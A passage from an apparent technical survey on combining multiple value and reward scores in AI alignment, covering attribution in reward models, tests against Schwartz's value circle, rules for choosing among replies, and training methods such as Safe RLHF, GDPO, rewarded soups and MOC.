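*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM, a reward model with nineteen scores, to Skywork, a reward model of the same size with one score. The comparison used about 695 pairs of replies that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity.

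Both models have 32 layers, each with two main components. Each component adds to the numbers in a shared list, and the final score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The score is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each of the 64 components, one from the original input, and a constant. Splitting the score this way is called attribution.

Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most for each kind of pair and measured how much the lists overlapped. In Skywork, any two lists shared nine or ten components. In ArmoRM, they shared six to eight. This looks like evidence that training on separate ratings makes a model's components more specialised.

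That reading is doubtful because, by default, the software treats ArmoRM as having a single score, the average of its nineteen. The comparison therefore seems to show how that average responds to different kinds of question, not how the helpfulness score differs from the safety score.

Attribution also failed to predict which components the score depended on. Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse reply and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a component's attributed contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair, Skywork's last layers contributed most to the score, but swapping components in its first layers changed the score far more.

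These correlations come from only one pair of replies for each of three dimensions, so the exact values mean little. The mismatch is unsurprising, because everything later in the model depends on how the early layers process the words, while other components can make up for the loss of a late component. But the mismatch means that a list of top contributors can't establish that two values have separate mechanisms.

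Nadaf also compared the internal directions associated with the four qualities. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. At least one pair of qualities therefore had nearly the same direction in ArmoRM, despite the model's separate outputs.

### Schwartz's circle as a test

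Some scores should overlap. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are compatible, so a text that promotes tradition will often promote conformity too. Forcing these two scores to be independent would make them less accurate. *Value Portrait* (2025) explains that when psychologists validate new questions about values, they check that the questions measure the intended values and that the values relate to each other as expected.

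Researchers can use the same idea to test learned scores by scoring a large, varied set of texts on all ten values and calculating the correlation for each of the 45 pairs. Correlations should be highest between neighbouring values and fall steadily with distance around the circle. Values on opposite sides should have negative correlations, which *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes as essential to the theory. A general halo would instead raise all the correlations, including those between opposites.

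A stricter test maps the values by their correlations and compares the map with the theoretical circle. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) gives the usual standard for a match as a score above 0.85 on Tucker's phi, a measure of similarity.

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, ran the simpler version on scores from a language model judge, Gemma 3. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat histories, which the researchers split into 5,869 conversations. Gemma 3 rated how strongly each person expressed each Schwartz value, or recorded that there was no evidence.

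| Distance around the circle | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.13 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.19 |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, and it hardly changed when the researchers removed differences in people's overall scores. But the instructions described Gemma as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and asked for all ten ratings at once. A model trained on text about the theory could reproduce the circle from memory, by rating conformity lower whenever it rates stimulation higher.

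Some evidence suggests that the ratings also reflected the conversations. Before seeing any results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value towards one person or group than another. Their non-neutral answers matched the direction of Gemma's ratings 71% of the time. The researchers had asked only about the largest differences they found for each participant, so agreement on typical differences is probably lower.

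Passing the circle test also doesn't rule out merged scores. If a scorer confuses two neighbouring values, their scores correlate more strongly, which makes the results look more like the circle. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, showed that such confusion is common. They asked 20 language models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of the errors, about twice the 24.4% expected from the models' general tendencies in choosing labels. Opposite values accounted for only 6.4%.

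Many of these errors went one way. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts, but made the reverse mistake in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. They thus read demands for equal treatment of everyone as kindness to people close by. Real compatibility between the two values wouldn't explain this imbalance. Developers should therefore check that neighbouring scores are no more closely correlated than people's own ratings of those values, and then try edits that separate them, such as changing who benefits from an act.

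Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tried building the circle into the scorer itself, a model trained to detect the nineteen refined values in sentences. Penalising the model during training for predicting values far from the correct ones helped no more than doing the same with a randomly ordered circle. Adjusting its predictions afterwards, to favour neighbours and discourage opposites, changed the predictions for about 2.5% of sentences and left accuracy almost the same. The adjusted predictions fit the circle slightly better, and randomly ordered circles didn't produce this gain. But the researchers measured the fit against the same circle they had used for the adjustment, so the improvement is weak evidence that the scores had become more distinct. Scores adjusted to fit the circle need to be checked in some other way.

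## Turning several scores into one choice of reply

A system that has scored every candidate reply on every value still needs a rule for choosing one. In the resignation example, reply A (resign) scores 0.9 on self-direction and −0.8 on security, B (a few mild remarks) scores 0.05 on both, and C (keep the job) scores −0.7 on self-direction and 0.9 on security. Without a rule, the system could discard a reply only if another was at least as good on both values and better on one. All three replies are on the Pareto front, the set of replies that can't be discarded this way, because A scores highest on self-direction, C scores highest on security, and B scores higher than A on security and higher than C on self-direction.

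### Five rules applied to the same replies

The most common rule is the weighted sum. If w is the weight on self-direction and 1 − w the weight on security, the system sends the reply with the highest total:

total = w × self-direction + (1 − w) × security

Another rule is to send the reply closest to a target profile, as Adams and colleagues did. If the target scores are t₁ and t₂ and the reply's own scores are s₁ and s₂, the straight-line distance between them is:

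distance = √((t₁ − s₁)² + (t₂ − s₂)²)

A developer can also set a minimum score m for one value and maximise the score for the other. The system then sends the reply with the highest s₁ among those with s₂ ≥ m.

Under strict priority, the system compares replies on the more important value and uses the other only to break ties. Reply y beats reply y′ if s₁(y) > s₁(y′), or if s₁(y) = s₁(y′) and s₂(y) > s₂(y′).

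Finally, the weights in a weighted sum can depend on the question x, as they do in ArmoRM:

total = w₁(x) × s₁ + w₂(x) × s₂

A user who mentions having a standing job offer and no dependants might get a weight of 0.7 on self-direction, while one who mentions two children and three months of savings might get 0.3. The first two rows of the table show the results.

| Rule | Setting | A | B | C | Choice |
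|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.7 on self-direction, 0.3 on security | 0.39 | 0.05 | −0.22 | A |
| Weighted sum | 0.3 on self-direction, 0.7 on security | −0.29 | 0.05 | 0.42 | C |
| Distance to a target | Target of (0.2, 0.2) | 1.22 | 0.21 | 1.14 | B |
| Minimum | Highest self-direction with security at least 0 | Excluded | 0.05 | −0.7 | B |
| Strict priority | Security first | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | C |
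| Strict priority | Self-direction first | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.7 | A |

The same scores can thus lead to any of the three replies, depending on the rule. Choosing the rule is as much a judgement about values as choosing the weights, although users are less likely to notice it.

A minimum is easy to explain, but a small change to it can change which reply the system chooses. Raising the minimum for security from 0 to 0.1 excludes B, and the system then tells the user to keep the job. An error of 0.1 in B's security score would have the same effect. The rule also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which training only on comparisons does not provide.

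Under strict priority, the less important value only breaks ties, so it would hardly ever count, because scores with several decimal places are almost never exactly equal. Treating small gaps as ties can make the preferences circular. Suppose three replies score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 on security and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on self-direction, and gaps of up to 0.07 in security count as ties. The second reply ties with the first on security and beats it on self-direction, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third on security, so each reply loses to one of the others.

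A target profile penalises replies that score above it. Suppose reply D (keep the job and build the business at weekends) scores 0.5 on self-direction and 0.6 on security. D scores higher than B on both values, but it is 0.5 away from the target of (0.2, 0.2), while B is only 0.21 away. Moving the target to (1, 1) solves this, because D is then 0.64 away and B is 1.34 away. A modest target makes sense only if the user wants a mild reply.

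People may choose in a somewhat similar way. Kerimi, Montgomery and Zakay (2011), in *Coming close to the ideal alternative*, propose that decision makers look for an option whose best scores are on the attributes that matter most to them. They show that minimising a weighted distance to an ideal option gives the same choice when the options have equal weighted sums.

### Why no weights choose reply B

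A user who adjusted the weights in a weighted sum would never get B. The totals for the three replies are:

- A: 0.9w − 0.8(1 − w) = 1.7w − 0.8
- B: 0.05w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.05
- C: −0.7w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 1.6w

As w rises from 0 to 1, A's total rises and C's falls. They meet when w is about 0.515, where both are about 0.076. The better of A and C therefore never scores below about 0.076, so B, which always scores 0.05, is never chosen. Using weights that don't add up to one wouldn't help, since doubling both weights, for example, doubles every total and leaves the order unchanged.

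*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the geometry. With two values, each reply is a point on a chart, and a weighted sum chooses the last point that a straight line touches as it slides outwards across the chart. The weights set the line's angle. B lies in a dent, slightly inside the straight line between A and C, so the sliding line reaches A or C last whatever its angle. Mathematicians call a Pareto front with such a dent non-convex.

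Raising B's scores slightly would barely help. If B scored 0.08 on both values, the system would choose it only when w was between about 0.513 and 0.518. A user moving a slider from security towards self-direction would still see the advice jump almost directly from "keep the job" to "resign".

This may be a small loss here, because B is a rather useless reply. If D were also a candidate, the weighted sum would choose it for any w between 0.2 and about 0.78. When a weighted sum keeps choosing extreme advice, a developer should first check whether the system generates any good compromises.

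It also matters whether the developer cares about each reply or the average over many conversations. A system that sent A 48% of the time and C 52% would average about 0.07 on self-direction and 0.08 on security, better than B on both, so B isn't on the Pareto front for averages. But each user gets only one reply, and nobody gets moderate advice. Training a model to raise its average scores doesn't discourage such a mixture.

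Some rules can choose replies in a dent. One is the Tchebycheff rule, which looks at how far each reply falls short of an ideal point on each value and chooses the reply whose largest shortfall is smallest:

largest shortfall = max(w₁(z₁ − s₁), w₂(z₂ − s₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the ideal scores. If both are 0.9, the best score available on either value, and both weights are 1, the largest shortfalls are 1.7 for A, 0.85 for B and 1.6 for C, so the system picks B. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, compared rules of this kind. A smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule performed most robustly when the Pareto front had large dents. The ideal point usually isn't known in advance, so the researchers estimated it and updated the estimate during training.

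Rules that are better in theory can be harder to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored several, including one that gives most weight to whichever objective is doing worst. That rule could in principle reach the dents, but some attempts to make such rules work produced a training signal too noisy for the algorithm to control. A system that only chooses among finished replies avoids these difficulties, and the choice takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

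### A text-adventure character with a target profile

Qiu and colleagues, who created ValueNet, used a target profile in LIGHT, a fantasy text-adventure game whose characters talk, act and show emotions. One character is a servant whose description includes "I do what I am told without question". The task is to predict what a character will say or do next.

The first version of the system, in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Utility* (2021), re-ranked the candidates using a single learned utility. Qiu and colleagues presented a later version in 2022, under the title *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*. It uses ten value scores and works in four steps:

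1. A neural network scores the candidates, using the conversation so far and a graph of the characters, their surroundings and what they are carrying.
2. The system rules out impossible actions, such as giving away a crown that the character doesn't have.
3. ValueNet's BERT scorer rates the character's description and the top three candidates on each of Schwartz's ten values.
4. The system re-ranks the three candidates by comparing their scores with the character's.

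The published formula for the last step is

u(a) = √(Σᵥ (fᵥ(p) − fᵥ(a))²)

Here a is a candidate, p is the character's description, and fᵥ is the score on value v. The quantity u is the distance between the candidate and the character, but the paper calls it the candidate's utility and describes the agent as maximising it. That would select the candidate least like the character. With a profile of (0.2, 0.2), for instance, it would select A, which is furthest away at 1.22. The researchers presumably minimised the distance or left out a minus sign, since their stated aim is decisions that fit the assigned role.

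The table shows what the value scores added. The "new settings" are scenarios that didn't appear in the training data.

| Prediction | Without value scores | With value scores | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, familiar settings | 78.5% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Dialogue, new settings | 72.3% | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| Action, familiar settings | 54.5% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Action, new settings | 55.4% | 57.5% | 71.9% |
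| Emotion, familiar settings | 26.1% | 26.1% | 27.0% |
| Emotion, new settings | 29.4% | 30.1% | 34.4% |

For dialogue, the gain is three more correct predictions per thousand. The paper gives no margins of error, so this could be due to chance. The gains for actions, about two percentage points, are more convincing, partly because they appear in both kinds of setting. An action such as stealing or hugging may also reveal a character's values more clearly than most lines of conversation.

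The test may understate the effect of the value scores. To predict dialogue, the system chooses from 20 lines, 19 of them random, and its choice counts as correct only if it is the line a human player used. Choosing another line counts as a mistake even if it suits the servant's values better. The re-ranking also can't help unless the right line is already among the top three.

The distance rule can wrongly penalize neutral remarks in ordinary conversation. A servant who cares strongly about conformity might score close to 1 on that value, while a harmless remark about the weather scores 0, so the rule treats the remark as a poor fit even though the servant could easily make it. A weighted sum would give the remark a neutral total, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

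### Helpfulness and safety in Sparrow and Llama 2

Developers of chat systems faced the same choice when they began scoring helpfulness and safety separately. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Sparrow, which had one reward model for people's overall preferences and another that estimated the probability that a reply followed each rule. Its 23 rules included bans on threats and financial advice.

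Sparrow could write eight candidate replies and send the one with the highest combined score:

combined score = [e^r / (e^r + e^r̄)] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The first part is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the reply to an average one, calculated from the reply's preference score r and the average preference score r̄. The second part is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each of the n rules.

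The nth root considerably weakens the effect of one low probability on the combined score, although a probability of zero still makes the whole score zero. Suppose a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but only a 1% chance of following the last. The geometric mean is still 0.81. If the reply's preference score is one point above average, the first part is 0.73 and the combined score is 0.59. A reply with an average preference score and a 99% chance of following each rule gets only 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.50. The system would therefore send the reply that almost certainly breaks a rule. The safer reply would win only if the other reply's chance of following the last rule were below about 0.016%.

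Glaese and colleagues instead trained Sparrow on the sum of the preference score and the average of the rule scores. They normalised both first so that neither would dominate just because its range was larger. Training on preferences alone produced replies that people liked much more but that broke more rules. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations.

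Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a switch. Its developers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, flagged prompts that might lead to unsafe replies, and used only one of the two scores for each reply:

- If the prompt was flagged, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

This comes close to strict priority for safety on flagged prompts, where helpfulness doesn't count. On other prompts, safety doesn't count once a reply's safety score reaches 0.15. In Meta's safety test, 89% of the replies below that threshold were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe replies scored at or above it. Those replies would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone if their prompts weren't flagged.

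The switch can also reverse the intended order, because it compares one reply's safety score with another's helpfulness score. For an unflagged prompt, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a reply with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05. The less safe reply gets the higher reward, however unhelpful it is. This may have been rare, but rejecting all replies with safety scores below 0.15 would avoid the problem.

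### Safe RLHF's limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (*Safe RLHF*, 2023) set a limit on harm and maximised helpfulness within it. They asked crowdworkers to compare replies separately for helpfulness and harm, and to label each reply safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when other workers gave a single overall preference.

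The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harm comparisons and the safety labels together trained a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful replies. The labels set the scale's zero point, which comparisons alone don't set. The training loss falls when unsafe replies get costs above zero and safe ones get costs below it, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe replies.

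Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The number d lets the developer make the limit stricter. To solve the problem, they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable weight on harm:

reward − λ × cost

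While the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and training concentrates on safety. Once the model meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives an explicit update:

ln λ(next) = ln λ + α × λ × (amount over the limit)

If λ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1, λ rises to about 1.05 when the average cost is 0.5 over the limit and falls to about 0.95 when it is 0.5 under.

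Limiting the average score is much weaker than limiting each reply's score. In the resignation example, requiring every reply to score at least 0 on security leads to B. If only the average has to be at least 0, a system can send A 53% of the time and C 47% of the time. This gives an average self-direction of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for B, but more than half the users get advice that scores −0.8 on security. Many very safe replies can also offset a few very harmful ones.

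Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's judgements. Safe RLHF also maximises a weighted sum at each moment, so its advantage must come from changing the weight during training or from ending with a better one. The fixed weights tested were far apart, and a weight of 1.5 or 3 might have come closer to matching Safe RLHF.

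After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. Those rounds included new human judgements and, from the second round, prompts written to expose weaknesses, so the limit on harm doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Researchers have since tried to strengthen or simplify the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO has a similar aim but uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the dialogue model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*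 (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier.

According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies still combine the rewards into one number before training. Some use a weighted sum with fixed weights, and others change the weights during training. Alternatives to the weighted sum include Lagrange multipliers and versions of the Tchebycheff rule.

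### Values without a fixed exchange rate

Every weighted sum sets a fixed rate for trading one value against another. With weights of 0.6 on security and 0.4 on self-direction, losing one point of security always lowers the total as much as losing 1.5 points of self-direction, whether the user has ample savings or is about to lose their home. Critics object that no such rate exists for some values.

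One version of the objection is that some goods are superior to others. Knutsson's *Value superiority* cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought it likely that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, and the view that torture is worse than any amount of mild headaches. Someone with such a view can still rank every option, but no finite weight will reproduce the ranking if pleasure or headaches can increase without limit.

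Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different version of the problem, that some options can't be ranked at all. If the secure job and the business were exactly equal to an undecided user, a pay rise of £10 a year should make them choose the job. Many people would remain just as undecided, which suggests that the options were never equal. A weighted sum can't represent this, because either one total is higher or the two are equal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of reward models trained on many people's judgements. Combining those judgements, usually by averaging or majority vote, forces incompatible values onto a common scale, and minority values tend to be outweighed.

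*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that enough helpfulness can therefore make up for a severe safety violation. This is a serious concern when scores have no upper limit, as with ordinary reward models, but it is easier to avoid when scores are capped. If both scores run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, helpfulness can rise by at most 2. If safety is weighted more than 20 times as heavily as helpfulness, a single step in safety outweighs any gain in helpfulness, so safety takes strict priority.

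Few people would want that priority in practice. A system that always sent the safest reply would refuse to explain how to cook with hot oil if refusing were even slightly safer. People also accept small risks for modest benefits whenever they drive to see a friend. The torture example also raises a problem if we imagine a series of pains from a mild headache to torture, each slightly worse than the last. If no number of headaches can outweigh torture, then at some step a slightly worse pain must outweigh any number of slightly milder ones, and it is hard to say which step that is.

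Defenders of weights can reply that a system has to send something, and that its choices will imply relative weights even if nobody writes them down. If it sends C rather than A, it gives up 1.6 points of self-direction to gain 1.7 points of security. A system using a weighted sum would do this only if its weight on security were at least 94% of its weight on self-direction. Further choices would narrow the range of possible weights. On this view, refusing to set weights only hides the trade-off from users and from anyone checking the system.

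Choices reveal trade-offs, but they needn't reveal a fixed rate. A system that always sends the reply whose lowest score is highest chooses consistently, and it prefers B to both A and C. A weighted sum would need a weight on self-direction below 0.5 to choose B over A and above 0.53 to choose B over C, so no single weight fits both choices. Strict priority is also consistent, yet it implies no finite rate unless the possible scores are limited, as in the safety example. The argument for an exchange rate therefore depends on the assumption that some gain on one value can always make up for a small enough loss on another, and even then the rate may vary from case to case.

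If the user can't rank the two options, choosing weights on the user's behalf would hide this. The system could instead describe what each option puts at risk and ask how long the savings would last. It would still need a rule that ranks this reply above A and C. Scores for self-direction and security alone may not provide one, because a reply that recommends neither option could score close to zero on both, as B does.

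## Training a dialogue model on several scores

Developers can combine the scores with a rule and use the result either to choose among finished replies or as a reward for training the dialogue model to write high-scoring ones. Training takes more work at the start, but afterwards the system doesn't have to write and score several candidates for every message. Training also makes flaws in the rule more serious, because the model adapts to whatever the rule rewards.

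### ValueNet's persona experiment

Qiu and colleagues tried this on Persona-Chat, a collection of about 11,000 conversations between people playing personas described in at least five sentences each. They started from GPT-2, an early language model, and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. They first trained each model to predict the human replies, then alternated between more of that training and reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes replies more likely if they receive a positive reward and less likely if they receive a negative one.

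The reward measures how well the values in the model's replies match those in its persona:

1. ValueNet's scorer gives each persona sentence and each generated reply a vector of ten value scores.
2. For each reply, the algorithm multiplies its vector by each persona sentence's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. It matches the reply to the sentence with the highest total, r. Qiu and colleagues normalise the vectors so that r lies between −1 and 1.
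3. Each persona sentence has an exponent, γ, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every reply matched to that sentence.
4. The algorithm adds up the replies' contributions and divides by N, the number of persona sentences:

R = (1/N) × Σ sign(r) × |r|^(sign(r) × γ)

In the paper's example, the persona includes "I like venture" and "I have a dog", and the model generates the replies "I plan to ski this weekend" and "Do you like skiing". Suppose these are the only two persona sentences and both replies match the first with r = 0.8. The exponent for that sentence rises to 3, so each reply contributes 0.8³ = 0.512, and the reward is their average, 0.512. If the second reply had matched the dog sentence equally well, both exponents would be 2 and the reward would be 0.64.

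The discount therefore encourages the model to draw on the whole persona, though it works unevenly. A perfect match of 1 is never reduced, however often the model repeats itself. With matches of 0.5, a second reply about the same sentence adds nothing, because 2 × 0.5³ equals 0.5².

The rule printed in Qiu and colleagues' preprint has a bigger problem with negative matches. The table shows what a reply contributes if it is the only reply matched to its sentence.

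| Best match, r | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −0.1 | −100 |
| −0.9 | −1.23 |

A reply that conflicts slightly with the persona is penalized 81 times as much as one that conflicts strongly, enough to cancel out a hundred perfect matches. Such cases may be uncommon, because r is negative only if the reply conflicts with every sentence in the persona. Qiu and colleagues may have meant to use 1/γ as the exponent for negative matches. The last two contributions would then be −0.32 and −0.95, and repeated conflicts would still be penalized more. Results varied little across five training runs, which suggests that the code didn't follow the printed rule or that negative matches were rare.

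The next table compares the models before and after adding value rewards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the human replies, so lower is better. F1 measures how many words the model's reply shares with the human one. The revised personas use different wording, so copying phrases from them helps less.

| Model and personas | Ranked the human reply first | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
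| GPT-2, original | 14.51% → 16.44% | 17.23 → 16.83 | 18.74 → 18.76 |
| DialoGPT, original | 20.20% → 20.97% | 14.38 → 13.84 | 20.16 → 20.22 |
| GPT-2, revised | 10.31% → 12.19% | 20.64 → 19.98 | 18.29 → 17.88 |
| DialoGPT, revised | 15.80% → 18.83% | 17.35 → 17.01 | 19.08 → 19.79 |

Qiu and colleagues report a significant improvement on every measure, but GPT-2's F1 fell on the revised personas, and DialoGPT's rose by only 0.06 on the original ones. The perplexity improvements are small but much larger than the variation between runs. The researchers also report a new record on Persona-Chat, but on the original personas, DialoGPT without any value rewards had already beaten the previous best system's perplexity (15.12) and F1 (19.77).

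Only the models with value rewards were trained with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the values themselves contributed. A different reward, such as one for mentioning the persona at all, might have helped just as much. The three measures also don't show whether the replies express the persona's values, because they all test how closely the model follows what one person happened to say.

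### Value scores as clues to emotion

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores as input to an emotion classifier instead of as a reward. They tested it on EmpatheticDialogues, which contains 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, each labelled with one of 32 emotions. They used BERT to convert the description of each situation into a list of numbers, added the description's ten value scores, and trained the classifier to predict the emotion from the combined list. Adding the scores raised accuracy from 42.9% to 45.7% with BERT, and from 41.8% to 44.0% with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

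They then put the predicted emotion in front of the user's message, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!". This lowered DialoGPT's perplexity from 13.48 to 12.32, and using the value scores to predict the emotion lowered it to 12.12. Most of DialoGPT's improvement therefore came from adding an emotion label, but with GPT-2 the label lowered perplexity by only 0.28 and the value scores lowered it by another 0.45.

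The comparison doesn't show that values in particular reveal emotions, because the value scorer was also trained on about 16,000 everyday scenarios that the ordinary classifier wasn't. A scorer trained on the same scenarios to predict something else, such as whether most people would approve, would have been a useful comparison.

### Normalising each reward before adding them

Persona-Chat's reward compares whole score vectors. Developers who have a separate reward for each quality more often add the rewards together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that developers usually do this too early.

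The problem arises with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and GRPO calculates each reply's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then apply this formula to the total. GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. The table compares the two methods for groups of two replies with two yes-or-no rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

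| Rewards for reply 1 | Rewards for reply 2 | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO learns equally strongly from the first two rows, although the second reply is better on one quality in the first row and on both in the second. Dividing the total by its standard deviation removes this difference. GDPO keeps it, because each reward on which the second reply is better adds 0.71 to that reply's advantage. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this rescaling, training sometimes failed.

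GDPO doesn't recover everything, as the last row shows. Liu, Dong and colleagues give a similar example with three replies, where two earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second. Their claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here is true for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two advantages add up to zero for every reply.

Normalising each reward separately can also hide the relative sizes of the differences between replies, which the total would reflect. Suppose two replies score 0.50 and 0.51 on security, and −0.7 and 0.9 on self-direction. In a group of two, GDPO turns both pairs of scores into −0.71 and 0.71, so a trivial difference in security counts as much as a large one in self-direction. This matters less for yes-or-no rewards than for value scores, which can fall anywhere in a range.

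In experiments, GDPO outperformed GRPO at using software tools, mathematics and programming. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored higher on both correct tool calls and correct formatting. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers within a length limit. Removing only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, as some developers do, worked less well because the model failed to learn the format for tool calls. Computers can check most of these rewards, so the results are little evidence of how well GDPO would work with noisier scores for values such as benevolence.

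Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that if one reward is much easier to obtain than another, the model may optimize for it even when the other has a larger weight. They had more success giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold. A developer could, for instance, reward a friendly tone only in replies whose facts are correct.

### SteerLM and rewarded soups

Each of these methods produces a model with one fixed balance between the rewards, so offering users a slider with eleven positions between security and self-direction would require training eleven models. Two approaches from 2023 avoid this. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use both as baselines in *Which Preferences to Train On?*.

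SteerLM puts the desired scores in the prompt. During training, the model is given each example reply with its scores, such as helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1, and learns to write replies that fit them. A user can then ask for a different combination. The method needs only ordinary training on examples, but whoever sets the scores has to know each one's range. The training data may also contain few replies with the combination a user wants.

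Rewarded soups trains one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters. With two models and a weight w on the first reward, the mixture is

θ = w × θ₁ + (1 − w) × θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' parameters. A developer can make a new mixture without further training, but nothing in the method trains the mixtures themselves. It relies on the halfway point between two good models also being a good model with a halfway balance. This is more plausible if the two models have changed little from their shared starting point.

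| Method | Dialogue models to train for two values and eleven settings | How a setting takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 11 | Selects a model |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | Determines how to average the models |
| SteerLM | 1 | Goes into the prompt as target scores |
| The two 2026 methods below | 1 | Goes into the prompt as weights |

### Models that follow weights in the prompt

In *One Model for All*, He and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a single model on many sets of weights. Their method, MOC, puts the weights in front of the user's message and maximises

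c₁ × (weighted sum of the rewards) − c₂ × max(0, D − φ)

D is the mean squared difference between the model's average rewards and the weights, and φ is the tolerance for that difference. At each step, the algorithm chooses c₁ and c₂ to improve both parts if possible. An approximation lowers the computing requirements enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

The second part of the formula treats the weights as target scores, which can penalise a better model. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. A model with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 has a weighted sum of 0.68 and D = 0. A model with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 is better on both, with a weighted sum of 0.84, but its D is 0.085, so the formula penalises it unless φ is at least that large. A weight represents how much a user cares about a quality, and someone who gives harmlessness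 80% of the weight presumably doesn't want helpfulness held down to 0.2.

Keeping rewards near the targets makes the settings more predictable. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained nine models on ordinary weighted sums, with weights on wood from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective dominated the results, but MOC's single model produced balances close to the requested ones. They report that in tests on language models, MOC followed the weights more closely than rewarded soups and other earlier methods, covered a better range of trade-offs and worked with weights it hadn't seen in training.

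Lee, Cho and Park write the weights in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model on the weighted sum alone. They focus on how to choose the training weights, which earlier methods draw at random from a distribution that the developer fixes in advance. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, mostly balanced weights produced hardly any variety, and drawing mostly extreme weights worked better.

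Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. An "adversary" program looks for weights that currently lead to low rewards and makes them more common, while the dialogue model learns to do better on them:

maximise over models [minimise over distributions of weights (average weighted reward)]

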